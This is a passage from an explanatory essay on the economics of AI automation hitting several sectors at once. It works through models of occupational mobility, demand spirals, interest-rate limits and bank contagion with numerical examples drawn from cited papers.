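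Some people may stop looking during that year, though. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models displaced workers who either retrain or leave the labour force for good. Adoption follows an S-curve, and displacement peaks at a rate of īκ/4, where ī is the share of routine tasks that firms eventually automate and κ is the speed of adoption. If ī is 20%, raising κ from 0.4 to 0.8 a year doubles the peak from 2% a year to 4%, while total displacement stays the same. In the model, the faster transition raises peak unemployment and leads to more permanent exits, because long queues and low wages discourage people.

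Levy Yeyati's model doesn't divide the economy into sectors, and if it were extended to several, its simplest version would understate how much their displaced workers compete. A fixed fraction of the unemployed retrain in each period, however many there are, so workers displaced from a second sector would not slow the retraining of those from the first. The two groups would affect each other only by lowering wages in the jobs they moved into, which leads more people to give up.

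### A network of occupations

A displaced paralegal can move easily into only some occupations. Researchers represent these options as a network, in which each point is an occupation and each link shows how easily people move from one to another. In *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, Dworkin (2019) linked jobs that need similar skills and found that the network makes automation harder on workers in some sectors and easier on those in others. In *Occupational mobility and automation*, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021) instead used workers' actual moves among 464 US occupations between 2010 and 2017.

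Links based on actual job moves reflect obstacles such as licences and low pay, but they also depend on where there were vacancies at the time. Links based on shared skills can include moves that few people have tried and some that employers would refuse. Both kinds of link join occupations, not sectors. Banks and law firms both employ accountants, for example, so an analyst has to translate automation in a sector into changes in each occupation before using the network.

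In their 2019 preprint, *Automation and occupational mobility*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues simulate the labour market in rounds of 6.75 weeks. In each round, employers first let go 1.6% of the workers in every occupation at random. If filled jobs and vacancies together exceed the number of jobs employers want, employers also cut 16% of the excess. They then open vacancies equal to 1.2% of the occupation's workers, plus 16% of any shortfall.

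Each unemployed worker sends one application. The probability that someone from occupation i applies to occupation j is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{v_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l v_l A_{il}},$$

where v is the number of vacancies and A is the strength of the link, including a link of 0.55 from each occupation to itself. Suppose paralegals have a link of 0.55 to paralegal work, 0.30 to compliance and 0.15 to clerical work, and there are 10, 20 and 20 vacancies in the three. About 21% of unemployed paralegals apply for clerical jobs. If banks automate compliance and close its vacancies, the figure rises to 35%. Clerks face more competition although nothing has changed in clerical work.

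Finally, each vacancy with applicants goes to one of them at random. Vacancies without applicants stay open, and unsuccessful applicants try again in the next round. The effects of automating different sectors interact even before jobs run out, because when there are more applicants, more of them choose the same vacancy. If law and banking each displace four workers, the ten vacancies are enough for all eight. But if each worker applies to one vacancy at random, automating both sectors leaves on average about 1.2 more people without work after the first round than the sum of the two separate effects.

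### Equal exposure, different neighbours

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues represented automation using Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of how likely it is that computers could do each occupation. They treated a probability of 0.72, for example, as a loss of 72% of the occupation's hours, a simplification they acknowledge. They spread the change over 30 years, with most of it happening in about ten.

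Unemployment in the model rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%. If workers could move equally easily between any two occupations, it would rise only from 4.1% to 4.7%. The restrictions on movement therefore more than double the increase.

Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation probability of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Electricians are at low risk from automation, but their long-term unemployment rises. According to the preprint, new vacancies at first make it easier for electricians to find work, but then people displaced from nearby occupations apply for the same jobs.

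Occupations close together in the network tend to have similar automation levels, so workers often lose their jobs at the same time as the people in the jobs they would move to. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues thought this caused the lasting effects on unemployment, and the results supported this explanation when they shuffled the automation levels at random among occupations. This is the best evidence from the model that automating related occupations together does extra harm, though they did not compare automating groups of occupations separately with automating them together.

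In the preprint's comparison of transitions over 20, 30 and 40 years, unemployment rose more when the transition was shorter. Cutting the total number of jobs by 5% also raised unemployment, including in occupations with little automation.

Their main scenarios keep the total number of jobs constant by shortening everyone's hours. Take two occupations with 100 workers each. If automation removes 60% of the hours in one and 20% in the other, the hours left equal what 120 workers used to do. If all 200 workers share those hours equally, the first occupation needs 67 workers and the second 133, so 33 people have to move. If automation removes 60% of the hours in both, nobody has to move.

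This explains why total unemployment barely changed when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used a different set of estimates, in which machine learning affects most occupations about equally. The result is no reassurance about AI that affects every sector at once, because the model assumes that working hours fall enough to keep everyone in a job. The model also leaves out wages, geography and purchases between sectors. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) have built a model in which AI changes wages, skills and occupational choices together.

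### Routes between jobs exposed to AI

Frey and Osborne's estimates predate language models. A more recent review, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), maps exposure to AI onto the US occupation network and describes two possible outcomes. Exposed workers might move easily because their skills are useful in many jobs, or job cuts in important clusters of occupations might block the routes people use to change occupation.

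*How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) examines the routes that US workers without four-year degrees take to better-paid jobs. For example, a cashier might become a customer service representative and then a human resources assistant. Only 51% of the routes from middle-rung jobs, such as customer service representative, to better-paid ones are not highly exposed to AI. Exposure here means that AI can do or help with many of a job's tasks, so it doesn't show that the job will disappear.

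Data on actual job moves suggest that workers in declining occupations have trouble moving into growing ones. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues studied US workers in highly exposed occupations between 2018 and 2024. Of those who left a declining occupation for a different one, 38% moved to another declining occupation and 28% to a growing one. After adjusting for the size of each occupation, they estimated that the odds of moving to a declining occupation were 5.2 times those of moving to a growing one. But the ratio was also about 3.4 for workers leaving stable occupations, so much of the difficulty of entering growing occupations is not specific to workers in declining ones.

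*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* is more optimistic. Of the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers are better placed than average to change jobs. However, this estimate is based on an index of workers' characteristics, which doesn't measure the number of vacancies. Even if all sixteen people in the law and banking example were highly adaptable, six would still be unemployed.

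### Search models

Economists use search models to study unemployment that arises because workers and employers take time to find each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) adds AI to a search model. The AI learns from workers, makes them more productive and eventually becomes able to replace them. When a firm gets the chance to replace a worker, the two renegotiate the wage, and the worker loses the job if they can't agree.

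With values chosen to fit US data, employment falls by 23%, about half of it within five years. Productivity rises by 366%, which Wang and Wong call a threefold gain. The long-run fall in employment comes almost entirely from one equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \mu H - \delta.$$

In Wang and Wong's model, an AI improves at a rate μ, faster when it has more workers to learn from, and deteriorates at a rate δ as errors appear. As it improves, it displaces more workers and has fewer to learn from. Its capability settles when learning just offsets deterioration, which happens when the share of people in work, H, equals δ/μ. Wang and Wong set δ to 0.462 and μ to 0.632, so employment falls from 95% to 73%. How exposed jobs are to AI affects how employment reaches that level, but not the level itself.

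Neither δ nor μ measures what the model needs. Wang and Wong set δ by assuming that an AI loses half its capability in 18 months, by analogy with Moore's law about computer chips. For μ, they start from a typical machine-learning "learning rate", which controls how much a program adjusts in each training step. They multiply it by working hours and by a 30% rate of AI use at work, the middle of a 20–40% range from surveys. The same formula gives an employment loss of about 42% if the rate of use is 40%, but at 20% the AI deteriorates faster than it learns and eventually becomes useless. If developers can improve AI without it learning from people at work, the equation doesn't apply.

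The model's economy can also settle into other steady states. In one, AI never becomes established. In another, AI improves without limit, and firms keep their workers because each worker's output keeps growing. Employment then rises modestly, though workers may receive a smaller share of income. For some parameter values, such as when firms have very strong bargaining power, employment can end up either high or low depending on what firms expect. With the main parameter values, only the outcome with a 23% loss is possible.

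Wang and Wong's model has only one sector, so it omits interactions between sectors. If the same AI learned from workers in both law and banking, layoffs in banking would slow its progress in law, which would benefit employment in law.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates AI systems that apply for jobs alongside 300 people. If the number of positions is fixed, as in the law and banking example, AI raises unemployment by 23.7 percentage points. If firms can create positions and AI costs 70% of a human wage, unemployment rises by only 4.1 points. When AI costs as much as a person, firms lay nobody off but expand less, and unemployment rises by 9.2 points because AI takes jobs that people would have filled. Fofanah chose the values for illustration, so the comparisons are more useful than the totals.

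### Where more jobs could come from

A network built from past moves contains no new occupations. Leontief and Duchin's fixed list of occupations went out of date partly because software developers had new job titles. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note in the preprint that automation has not so far caused persistently high unemployment, and that people have moved into new occupations and worked shorter hours. New occupations could prevent the harmful interaction in law and banking if they supplied six more vacancies in time, if displaced workers could fill them, and if AI could not do the new work too.

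People can also make moves that were rare in the past. To represent retraining, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues added links between occupations with similar activities, and automation then did less harm in their model. However, some people stop working instead of changing occupations. Levy Yeyati cites research on US areas exposed to Chinese imports, where employment losses lasted more than a decade and many people left the labour force permanently.

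Retirement could reduce the number of people who need new jobs. If four of the eight workers leaving each sector were retiring, only eight people would be looking for work, and ten vacancies would be enough. But a firm that shrinks by not replacing retirees also removes vacancies that a displaced worker or a school-leaver could have filled. The retirements may also happen in different industries from the job losses. According to *Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026), AI and robots can most easily replace people in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Health and agriculture have older workforces and less scope for automation. Retirements there will open vacancies, but a bank teller would have to retrain to become a nurse.

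Growing demand could create more jobs than any of these. OpenAI has a framework, covering 921 US occupations, for assessing whether lower prices will increase demand enough to make up for the labour AI saves. In Fofanah's simulation, AI raises unemployment by 7.2 points when customers respond weakly to lower prices, but by close to zero when they respond very strongly. The simulation doesn't account for unemployed people cutting their spending. Even if demand grows, new jobs may arrive later than the layoffs. In Fofanah's main scenario, AI raises unemployment by 8.3 points when it first enters the market. The increase shrinks to 2.9 points as firms expand and rehire, then grows again to 4.5 points.

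## When displaced workers are also customers

The six people left without work when law and banking both automate also stop buying things. An input-output model that fixes final demand leaves out this lost spending. To include it, suppose households in the two-sector economy of manufacturing and services spend 75% of their wages, split equally between the two products. With a wage bill of 96, they buy 72 of the 120 units of final demand. Government, investors and foreigners buy the other 48, also split equally, and their purchases don't change.

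### Fewer wages, fewer sales

When final demand is F, split equally, each sector's output is also F. The wage bill is then wF, where w is the wages paid per unit of manufacturing plus the wages paid per unit of services, or 0.8 at the start. Final demand therefore has to satisfy

$$F = 48 + 0.75\,wF, \quad \text{so} \quad F = \frac{48}{1 - 0.75\,w}.$$

Automation again cuts labour per unit by a third.

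| Sector that automates | Final demand | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 120.0 | 96.0 | 24.0 |
| Manufacturing | 101.1 | 70.7 | 30.3 |
| Services | 91.4 | 57.9 | 33.5 |
| Both | 80.0 | 42.7 | 37.3 |

Automating both sectors cuts final demand by a third. But the joint loss of 40 is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, 47.5.

This happens because the later rounds of losses shrink faster once both sectors have automated. At the original output, automating both sectors removes 32 in wages and therefore 24 in household spending, which is the sum of the 9 and the 15 that the sectors remove separately. Lower sales then put more people out of work, those people spend less, and the process repeats. Before automation, each unit of lost sales would have removed another 0.6 in spending. After both sectors automate, it removes only 0.4, because each unit takes less paid labor to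 make.

The example pessimistically assumes that firms keep their prices unchanged, owners spend none of their extra profits, displaced workers receive no benefits and find no other work, and neither the government nor the central bank responds. It also assumes that the machines are free, which is why profits rise even though sales fall. Relaxing these assumptions changes the size of the loss and, in some cases, the sign of the interaction.

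### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built their model to show why firms don't hold back from laying off workers even if this loses them customers. It describes a single sector with N identical firms.

Using AI for a task saves the employer s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The displaced worker recovers part of the lost income from a new job or from benefits but spends less, so the sector loses sales of ℓ. This loss is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is now the wage for one task, η is the share of it that the worker recovers, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the sector's products. The N firms divide the sector's sales equally, so the firm that automated loses only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k is the rate at which the difficulty increases.

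A firm goes on automating until the next task is too much trouble to be worth the saving. The share of tasks it automates is

$$\alpha_{\text{separately}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \quad \text{whereas} \quad \alpha_{\text{jointly}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

is the share that would give the firms the highest total profit.

One illustration has seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30 and k equal to 1. Workers recover 30% of lost income and spend half their income in the sector. Automating a task saves 0.70 but reduces the sector's sales by 0.35, of which the automating firm bears 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, almost twice the 35% that would be best for the firms as a group. Compared with no automation, owners gain about 1.6% of the original wage bill and workers lose 45% of their income. If firms automated only 35% of tasks, owners would gain 6.1% and workers would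 lose 25%.

Competition makes the problem worse. Two firms with the same costs would each automate 52.5% of their tasks, while a single firm, which bears the whole loss of sales, would stop at 35%. Talking to one another doesn't help the firms, because each one does best by automating 65% whatever the others do. A firm that kept its promise to stop at 35% would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

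In the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm's automation imposes an externality on the others. But because demand falls linearly as firms automate, one firm's automation doesn't lead its rivals to automate more, so there is no cascade. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race, though an arms race in the usual sense appears only in an extension where AI also raises output per task and firms automate to take sales from one another.

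The sign of the externality depends on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. If they moved into better-paid work, η would exceed 1, automation would create demand, and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because past studies of displaced workers have found large and lasting earnings losses.

They also argue that a model with many sectors would show a larger problem, since a layoff in one industry reduces spending on the products of all the others. TMCnet (2026) repeated this point in its report on the paper, with the caution that detecting the effect would take more displacement than has occurred so far. But they make the argument in one paragraph and don't model it. Part of the argument is clearly right, because a company that owned every factory would count the manufacturing sales it lost through its own layoffs but still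 ignore the lost sales of services.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also expect the sectors' losses to add to one another in "reinforcing demand spirals". The two-sector economy has such a spiral, which turns 24 of lost spending into 40, but the joint loss is still smaller than the sum of the losses from automating each sector separately. Adding sectors makes the total loss larger, but it doesn't by itself make automating them together worse than automating them separately.

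### When policy runs out of room

Suppose the government or the central bank tries to keep final demand at 120. It has to generate 9 in extra spending if manufacturing automates, 15 if services do, and 24 if both do. Since 24 is exactly the sum of 9 and 15, the two shocks don't interact as long as policy can supply whatever spending is needed.

If policy can supply at most 16, it can fully offset automation in either sector alone. When both automate, it falls 8 short, and final demand drops by 13.3 to 106.7, compared with 80 when policy does nothing. Policy's capacity is a buffer, like the vacancies open to displaced workers. The whole loss is an interaction effect, so sector-by-sector studies would have predicted no loss.

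The floor under interest rates is usually what limits a central bank. It supports demand by making borrowing cheaper, but it can't cut its rate much below zero because people can hold cash instead. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) examine how automation could push an economy to that floor. In their model, workers spend all their wages, and owners of capital save more of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so a fall in demand causes unemployment.

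They start with a central bank that holds the real interest rate fixed. Suppose output is 100 and 40 of it goes to owners of capital. Workers spend all of the remaining 60, so the owners' own consumption and investment must account for 40. With the interest rate fixed, that figure doesn't change. If automation raises the capital share from 40% to 43%, the owners' income still has to be 40, which is possible only if output falls:

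$$Y = \frac{40}{0.43} \approx 93.$$

With Fornaro and Wolf's parameters, employment ends up about 13% below full employment, and output drops by 7%, although the same technology could have raised it by 10%. Firms that expect weak sales also don't invest in the machines they would need to produce more. A firm that automates may even sell less than before, because everyone's spending falls along with the firm's costs. Fornaro and Wolf call this result a "paradox of productivity".

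A second wave of automation that raised the capital share by another three points would lower output to 87. The joint loss of 13.0 is again slightly less than twice the first loss. So redistribution from workers to owners has much the same effect here as in the two-sector example, and the harmful interaction must again come from the limit on policy.

When the central bank in the model does respond, the slump becomes a boom. The interest rate needed for full employment rises at first, because firms are investing in automation. After the investment boom it falls below its original level, because workers receive a smaller share of income. In the version with a floor, the real interest rate on bonds starts at 0.5% and can't go below zero. Some years into the transition the bank can't cut the rate any further, and output settles below what the economy could produce. Two sectors that automate together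 would therefore both need support in the years when the bank is least able to provide it. If one automated later, its investment boom might make up for some of the demand lost in the other, but Fornaro and Wolf's model has a single sector, so it can't be used to test this.

Inflation can constrain the central bank earlier. Automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. If employers are reluctant to cut pay, real wages fall only when prices rise, and a central bank that refuses to accept any inflation causes unemployment. Kevin Warsh, then a likely future chair of the US Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would hold prices down by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf find that this effect eventually dominates, but that inflation is higher in the first years.

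Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, and they call their calibration highly speculative. The 7% fall depends on the central bank not cutting its real interest rate as unemployment rises, and most central banks would cut it. Hitting the floor on interest rates is a more realistic danger, but the risk depends on how low rates already are when automation arrives.

### Two sectors and one interest rate

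A central bank can't set one interest rate for law firms and another for hospitals. Brault and colleagues study the consequences in a model of a two-sector economy where AI affects only the smaller sector, which accounts for 30% of spending. They assume that wages can't fall in the short run and that firms adjust their prices only partly.

The central bank's policy rate starts at about 4.2%. If AI makes workers in the adopting sector more productive at their existing tasks, the bank has to cut the rate by 1.48 percentage points to restore full employment there. If AI automates tasks instead, with the same effect on what the sector could produce, the bank has to cut it by 3.34 points. Either cut also raises spending on the other sector, where everyone already has a job, so prices there go up. The bank therefore has to choose between unemployment in one sector and inflation in the other. At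 the margin, lowering the unemployment rate by one percentage point adds about two points of inflation.

Layoffs don't reduce spending in this model. It has one representative household, which receives both wages and profits, and the interest rate alone sets how much it spends. Unemployment appears because the adopting sector needs fewer workers to produce what it can sell. Automation also lowers the sector's output if the central bank doesn't respond. The sector's firms all want more machines at once, but the supply is fixed in the short run, so the cost of using machines rises and pushes up prices.

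Brault and colleagues always leave one sector unchanged, but some of their other results suggest what would happen if both automated. Making the automating sector larger raises total unemployment in proportion but doesn't change the necessary rate cut. So if the two sectors automated to the same extent, their unemployment would roughly add up, but one cut of about 3.34 points would be enough for both, since cheaper borrowing increases spending everywhere. Neither sector would already be at full employment and overheat when rates fell. In the model, inflation at full employment is also lower when the automating sector is larger. A central bank with one interest rate can therefore respond more easily to a shock that affects every sector than to one that affects a single sector.

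Movement between sectors has the opposite effect. When workers can change sectors freely, the interest rate cut needed in response to automation falls from 3.34 percentage points to 1.05, because people leave the automating sector for the one that is still hiring. If that sector automates too, they have no reason to move, and the cut needed presumably returns to about 3.34 points. A central bank that had easily handled automation in the first sector would then need to cut rates about three times as far, which it could do from 4.2% but not from 2%.

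These models start with a technology that allows more output. Economists have also studied sudden falls in a sector's output, which are closer to an AI outage than to automation. In a "Keynesian supply shock", lost production in one sector causes an even larger fall in demand. According to Brault and colleagues, Guerrieri and co-authors (2022) found that such shocks can spread through household incomes when people are not fully insured, especially if the sectors' products are complements. If restaurants close, for example, taxis lose business from restaurant staff who have lost their pay and from diners who no longer need a ride.

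Two shocks do not necessarily make each other worse, even when sectors are this strongly linked. Suppose restaurants normally sell 100 and taxis 60. Closing the restaurants costs 100 in meals and 30 in taxi fares, and grounding the taxis costs 60 in fares and 20 in meals. If both stop, the loss is 160, not the 210 from adding the separate losses, because that sum counts 30 in fares and 20 in meals twice. The joint loss would exceed the sum only if it exhausted a buffer, for example by using up the savings of people who could have coped with one shock, or by making borrowers default on their loans.

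### Who spends the money that firms save?

The best-known story of demand collapse contains a harmful interaction between the automation of two sectors. Imas tells it in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* as a parable suggested by Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, fish become cheap, and output rises. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no wages and buy nothing. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, so the island sells 200 units, although it could produce 10,000.

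In the parable, automating either sector alone would raise output, but automating both lowers it. This happens because workers displaced from one sector depend on the other for jobs, and owners don't want to buy more however low prices fall. Workers would still have wages to spend if they could find jobs elsewhere, and owners who wanted more would buy what workers no longer could.

In Imas's numerical example, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of it, while owners receive the other 40% and spend 20% of it, so on average 62% of income goes back into spending. Households also buy 38 units whatever their income, which makes output 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. After AI arrives, labour's share drops to 5% and prices fall by 30%. The purchases that don't depend on income rise only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Only 23.5% of income now goes back into spending,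 so output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink because the assumptions needed are too extreme, including a collapse in labour's share. That isn't quite right for this example, where output falls as soon as labour's share drops below about 57%. The extreme assumptions here are that a 30% fall in prices adds only 5% to the spending that doesn't depend on income, and that the money owners save pays for nothing. With labour's share at 5%, the spending that doesn't depend on income would have to double from 38 to keep output at 100. The dispute is therefore more about what people with money do next than about how much work AI takes over.

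Owners might spend their extra profits. In the two-sector economy, if they spent half, final demand would fall from 120 to 98 when both sectors automate, instead of to 80. If they spent 75%, the same share as workers, it would stay at 120. Imas adds that every generation has found new things to want, and that AI may supply some, such as treatments that extend life. Owners' spending would do less to solve the problem that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. In their illustration, if owners spent half their profits in the sector, firms would still automate 61% of their tasks, down from 65%, because each firm would still ignore most of the sales its rivals lose.

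Firms might also cut their prices. Suppose they pass on all their savings from automation and keep the same profit per unit, while the other buyers keep spending 48 in nominal terms.

| Sector that automates | Units sold to final buyers | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 120.0 | 96.0 |
| Manufacturing | 128.0 | 89.1 |
| Services | 134.6 | 84.9 |
| Both | 144.0 | 76.8 |

With full price cuts, the slump disappears. People have less money to spend, but it buys more, and the quantity sold rises by a fifth. The interaction in wages also changes sign. Without price cuts, automating both sectors cost workers 10 less than the combined losses from automating each alone, but with full cuts it costs them 1.2 more. A forecaster would need to know how firms set prices to judge whether simultaneous automation is especially bad for workers.

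Competition usually forces firms to pass some of the savings on as lower prices, so the actual outcome probably lies between the two tables. But automation doesn't always make production cheaper at once. In Brault and colleagues' model, a surge in demand for machines raises costs, so more flexible prices make things worse, and the necessary rate cut grows from 3.34 points to 5.99, which is more than the initial interest rate. When AI makes workers more productive without taking over their tasks, flexible prices eliminate the unemployment.

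Savings can also finance investment. In Imas's example, investment starts at 15% of output. It would have to exceed 50% of output to absorb everything owners save after wages collapse, which is hard to imagine if firms doubt they can sell what they already make. With a floor under interest rates, output in this version falls to about 37. A smaller fall in wages would leave a smaller gap, and building data centres and other equipment for AI could fill much of it for a time. Fornaro and Wolf point out that if AI also raised long-run growth, both investment and owners' consumption might rise in anticipation.

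Finally, governments can transfer income from owners to workers. If both sectors in the two-sector economy automate and output stays at 120, wages fall by 32 and profits rise by 32. Transferring that 32 to workers would restore their spending and leave owners with the profits they had at the start. The result is this favourable only because the machines are free, but it does show that an economy can lack demand without lacking resources.

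Proposals differ in how to make the transfer. Imas favours a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays dividends to everyone, with stakes that people can't sell. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on employment, which raise workers' incomes and reduce firms' costs. In their model, this supports demand when interest rates are at the floor and holds down inflation in the early years. A universal basic income would also support sales, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that it wouldn't change how much firms automate, since a firm would receive its share of the extra sales whether or not it replaced its workers. They argue that only a tax on automation would fully correct firms' decisions about how much to automate.

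### Lower output without a shortage of demand

In some models, automation reduces output even though firms can sell everything they make. *Robots Are Us*, a paper by Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarises, presents one such model. Young people work and save for retirement, and their savings pay for machines and buildings. As software lasts longer, old code competes with new programmers and wages fall, so the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less capital. When the young save a much larger share of their wages, everyone ends up better off.

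The problem in this model is too little saving, whereas in a demand collapse it is too much. The two problems call for different policies, since giving money to people who spend it at once would not rebuild the capital stock. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have a long time to react.

Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, finds a quicker fall in an economy with one firm, the only seller and employer. Suppose the firm produces 100 with its workers and pays them 40, leaving a profit of 60. If the same machines running on AI could produce 61 with no workers, the firm would dismiss everyone. Its profit would rise by 1 and output would fall by 39. As AI improved further, output would recover and eventually pass 100. Barkan's model works in much this way. Employment starts to fall when AI passes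 a threshold of productivity, and reaches zero once AI is about 20% more productive than that threshold.

Barkan presents the result as a consequence of missing competition, because models of competitive markets have found that higher productivity raises output. However, most of those models also assume that people work the same hours whatever the wage, as Barkan notes, and Barkan's model drops that assumption as well. To see which change matters, take an economy with many competing firms, flexible prices and wages, and 100 machines. Output is the square root of machines times workers. With 100 people at work it is 100, and each worker and each machine earns 0.5. People work less when pay falls, in proportion to the wage. Now let AI run a machine without workers and produce a units with it. Firms begin to use it when a exceeds 0.5, and output becomes

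$$Y = 100\,a + \frac{12.5}{a^2},$$

where the first term is the income of the machines' owners and the second is wages.

At a = 0.6, firms have moved about 42 machines to AI, the wage has fallen to 0.42, and 83 people still work. Partial automation has lowered output by about 5%, to 94.7, and output doesn't return to 100 until a reaches about 0.81. If all 100 people had kept working at whatever wage they could get, output would have risen to 101.7. Partial automation can therefore reduce output in a competitive economy, but only if people respond to lower pay by working less.

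Such a fall in GDP can occur even when the economy as a whole is better off. The 17 people who stopped working in the example did so because they valued their time more than the new wage. Owners gain 10, and workers lose 15.3 in wages but regain free time worth 7.6 to them. The overall gain is about 2.4, even though GDP is 5.3 lower. Workers are still worse off unless the owners share their gain. If the same 17 people had wanted to work at the going wage and couldn't find a job, the national accounts would show the same fall in GDP.

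## Financial contagion and stress tests

A paralegal who loses their job may spend less in shops and stop paying their mortgage. Any loss on the mortgage reduces the bank's capital, which is its assets minus its debts. Capital is a buffer, like the vacancies open to displaced workers or a carmaker's stock of steel. If losses use it up, the bank can't fully repay its lenders, which may include other banks.

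Economists have several methods for tracing losses through the financial system, which differ in how they model the spread of a loss from one institution to the next. These methods can give different answers, even for the same two banks, about whether automating two sectors together does more damage than automating each alone.

### A bank that survives either shock

Suppose Bank A has capital of 10 and lends to law firms and software companies. A loses 7 if AI ruins the borrowers in one sector, and 14 if it ruins them in both. A can survive one loss, but both would leave it unable to repay 4 of what it borrowed from Bank B. B has capital of only 3, so it would fail too.

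The total loan loss is the sum of the losses from each sector. No bank fails when borrowers in only one sector default, but two fail when borrowers in both sectors default, so the interaction effect accounts for both failures. A supervisor who tested each sector separately would conclude that both banks were safe.

### Clearing: who can pay whom

Eisenberg and Noe's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001) contains the standard way to work out what each bank ends up paying. A bank pays everything it owes or, if it can't, everything it has:

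$$p_i = \min\Big(d_i,\ e_i + \sum_j \pi_{ji}\, p_j\Big),$$

where pᵢ is what bank i pays, dᵢ is what it owes, eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the banking system, such as loans to firms, and πⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. What one bank can pay depends on what the others pay it, so the payments have to be solved together. The analyst starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, finds the ones that can't, reduces their payments and repeats until no more banks fail.

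In the example, A has 26 left after repaying its depositors, and it owes B 16. B has 7 in other assets and owes its depositors 20. If A loses 7, it has 19 left and still pays B in full. If A loses 14, it has only 12 left, all of which goes to B. B then has 19, which is 1 less than it owes its depositors.

In this calculation, the banks pass losses on without adding to them. Of the 14 that A loses on its loans, A's owners bear 10, B's owners bear 3 and B's depositors bear 1. The interaction effect measured in money is therefore zero, even though the two shocks together cause both banks to fail and neither shock alone causes any failure. A monetary interaction appears only if failure is itself expensive, for instance because a failed bank has to sell its loans cheaply. If each failure costs another 2, the joint loss is 18, and 4 of that is an interaction effect.

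### Why dense links help until they don't

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that dense links between banks absorb small shocks and spread large ones. To see why, suppose A borrowed 4 from each of four banks instead of 16 from B. Each of the four has capital of 3 and owes money only to depositors. A lends to firms in four sectors and loses 7 for each sector whose borrowers fail.

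| Sectors that fail | A's loss | A's shortfall | Other banks that fail, one lender | Other banks that fail, four lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

When two sectors fail, the four lenders lose 1 each and survive, whereas a single lender would fail. Together the four can absorb 12, and a larger shortfall makes them all fail at once. With a single lender, that larger shortfall causes only one further failure, but B's depositors, or whoever insures them, bear 13 of the loss.

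In the full model, the turning point depends on how much spare money the whole banking system has. A large shock can spread even when banks have few links, because if each bank borrows from one other in a ring, losses can travel all the way round. Large shocks do less damage when banks form groups with little lending between them.

The result matters for automation because testing one sector at a time applies only small shocks, which make dense links look safe. In the table, A's four lenders survive the failure of any one, two or three sectors, even though A itself fails when two sectors fail. A supervisor who tested no further might encourage other banks to spread their borrowing in the same way, although it is the worse arrangement if all four sectors automate at once.

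### DebtRank: losses before default

In a clearing calculation, A's lenders lose nothing until A's capital is gone. Real lenders react sooner, because a loan to a weakened bank is riskier and therefore worth less. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012) designed *DebtRank* to include these earlier losses. If h is the share of its capital that a bank has lost, the next step for B is

$$h_B^{\text{new}} = \min(1,\ h_B + W h_A),$$

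where W is B's lending to A divided by B's capital, up to a maximum of 1. Each bank passes on its distress once, so losses can't circulate forever. A bank's DebtRank is the share of the network's total value that its distress would destroy elsewhere.

B has lent A 16 against capital of 3, so W is 1. Under DebtRank, if one sector's borrowers fail, A and B each lose 70% of their capital, which is 2.1 for B. If both sectors' borrowers fail, each bank loses all its capital, so B loses 3, less than the 4.2 obtained by adding its separate losses. In the clearing calculation, B lost no capital in either single-sector case and all 3 in the joint case. With the same loans and shocks, the interaction therefore harms B's owners under clearing and benefits them under DebtRank.

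Clearing and DebtRank differ in what they assume lenders do while A can still pay. Under clearing, lenders wait, which suits a loan that B plans to hold until A repays it, while DebtRank suits a loan that B has to revalue every day. A later version of DebtRank by Bardoscia and colleagues (2015) removes the upper limit on W, so a loss in one sector is enough to make B fail. This version reduces the value of B's loan by 70%, which is hard to believe when A can still repay everyone.

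### Fire sales through common holdings

Losses can also spread between institutions that have never lent to one another. A bank that loses money may have to sell assets to bring its debts back into line with its capital. The sale lowers the price, and everyone else who holds the same asset takes a loss. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015) modelled this in *Vulnerable Banks* by assuming that banks sell enough to return to a target ratio and that prices fall in proportion to the amount sold. Under those assumptions, the combined effect of two moderate shocks is the sum of their separate effects.

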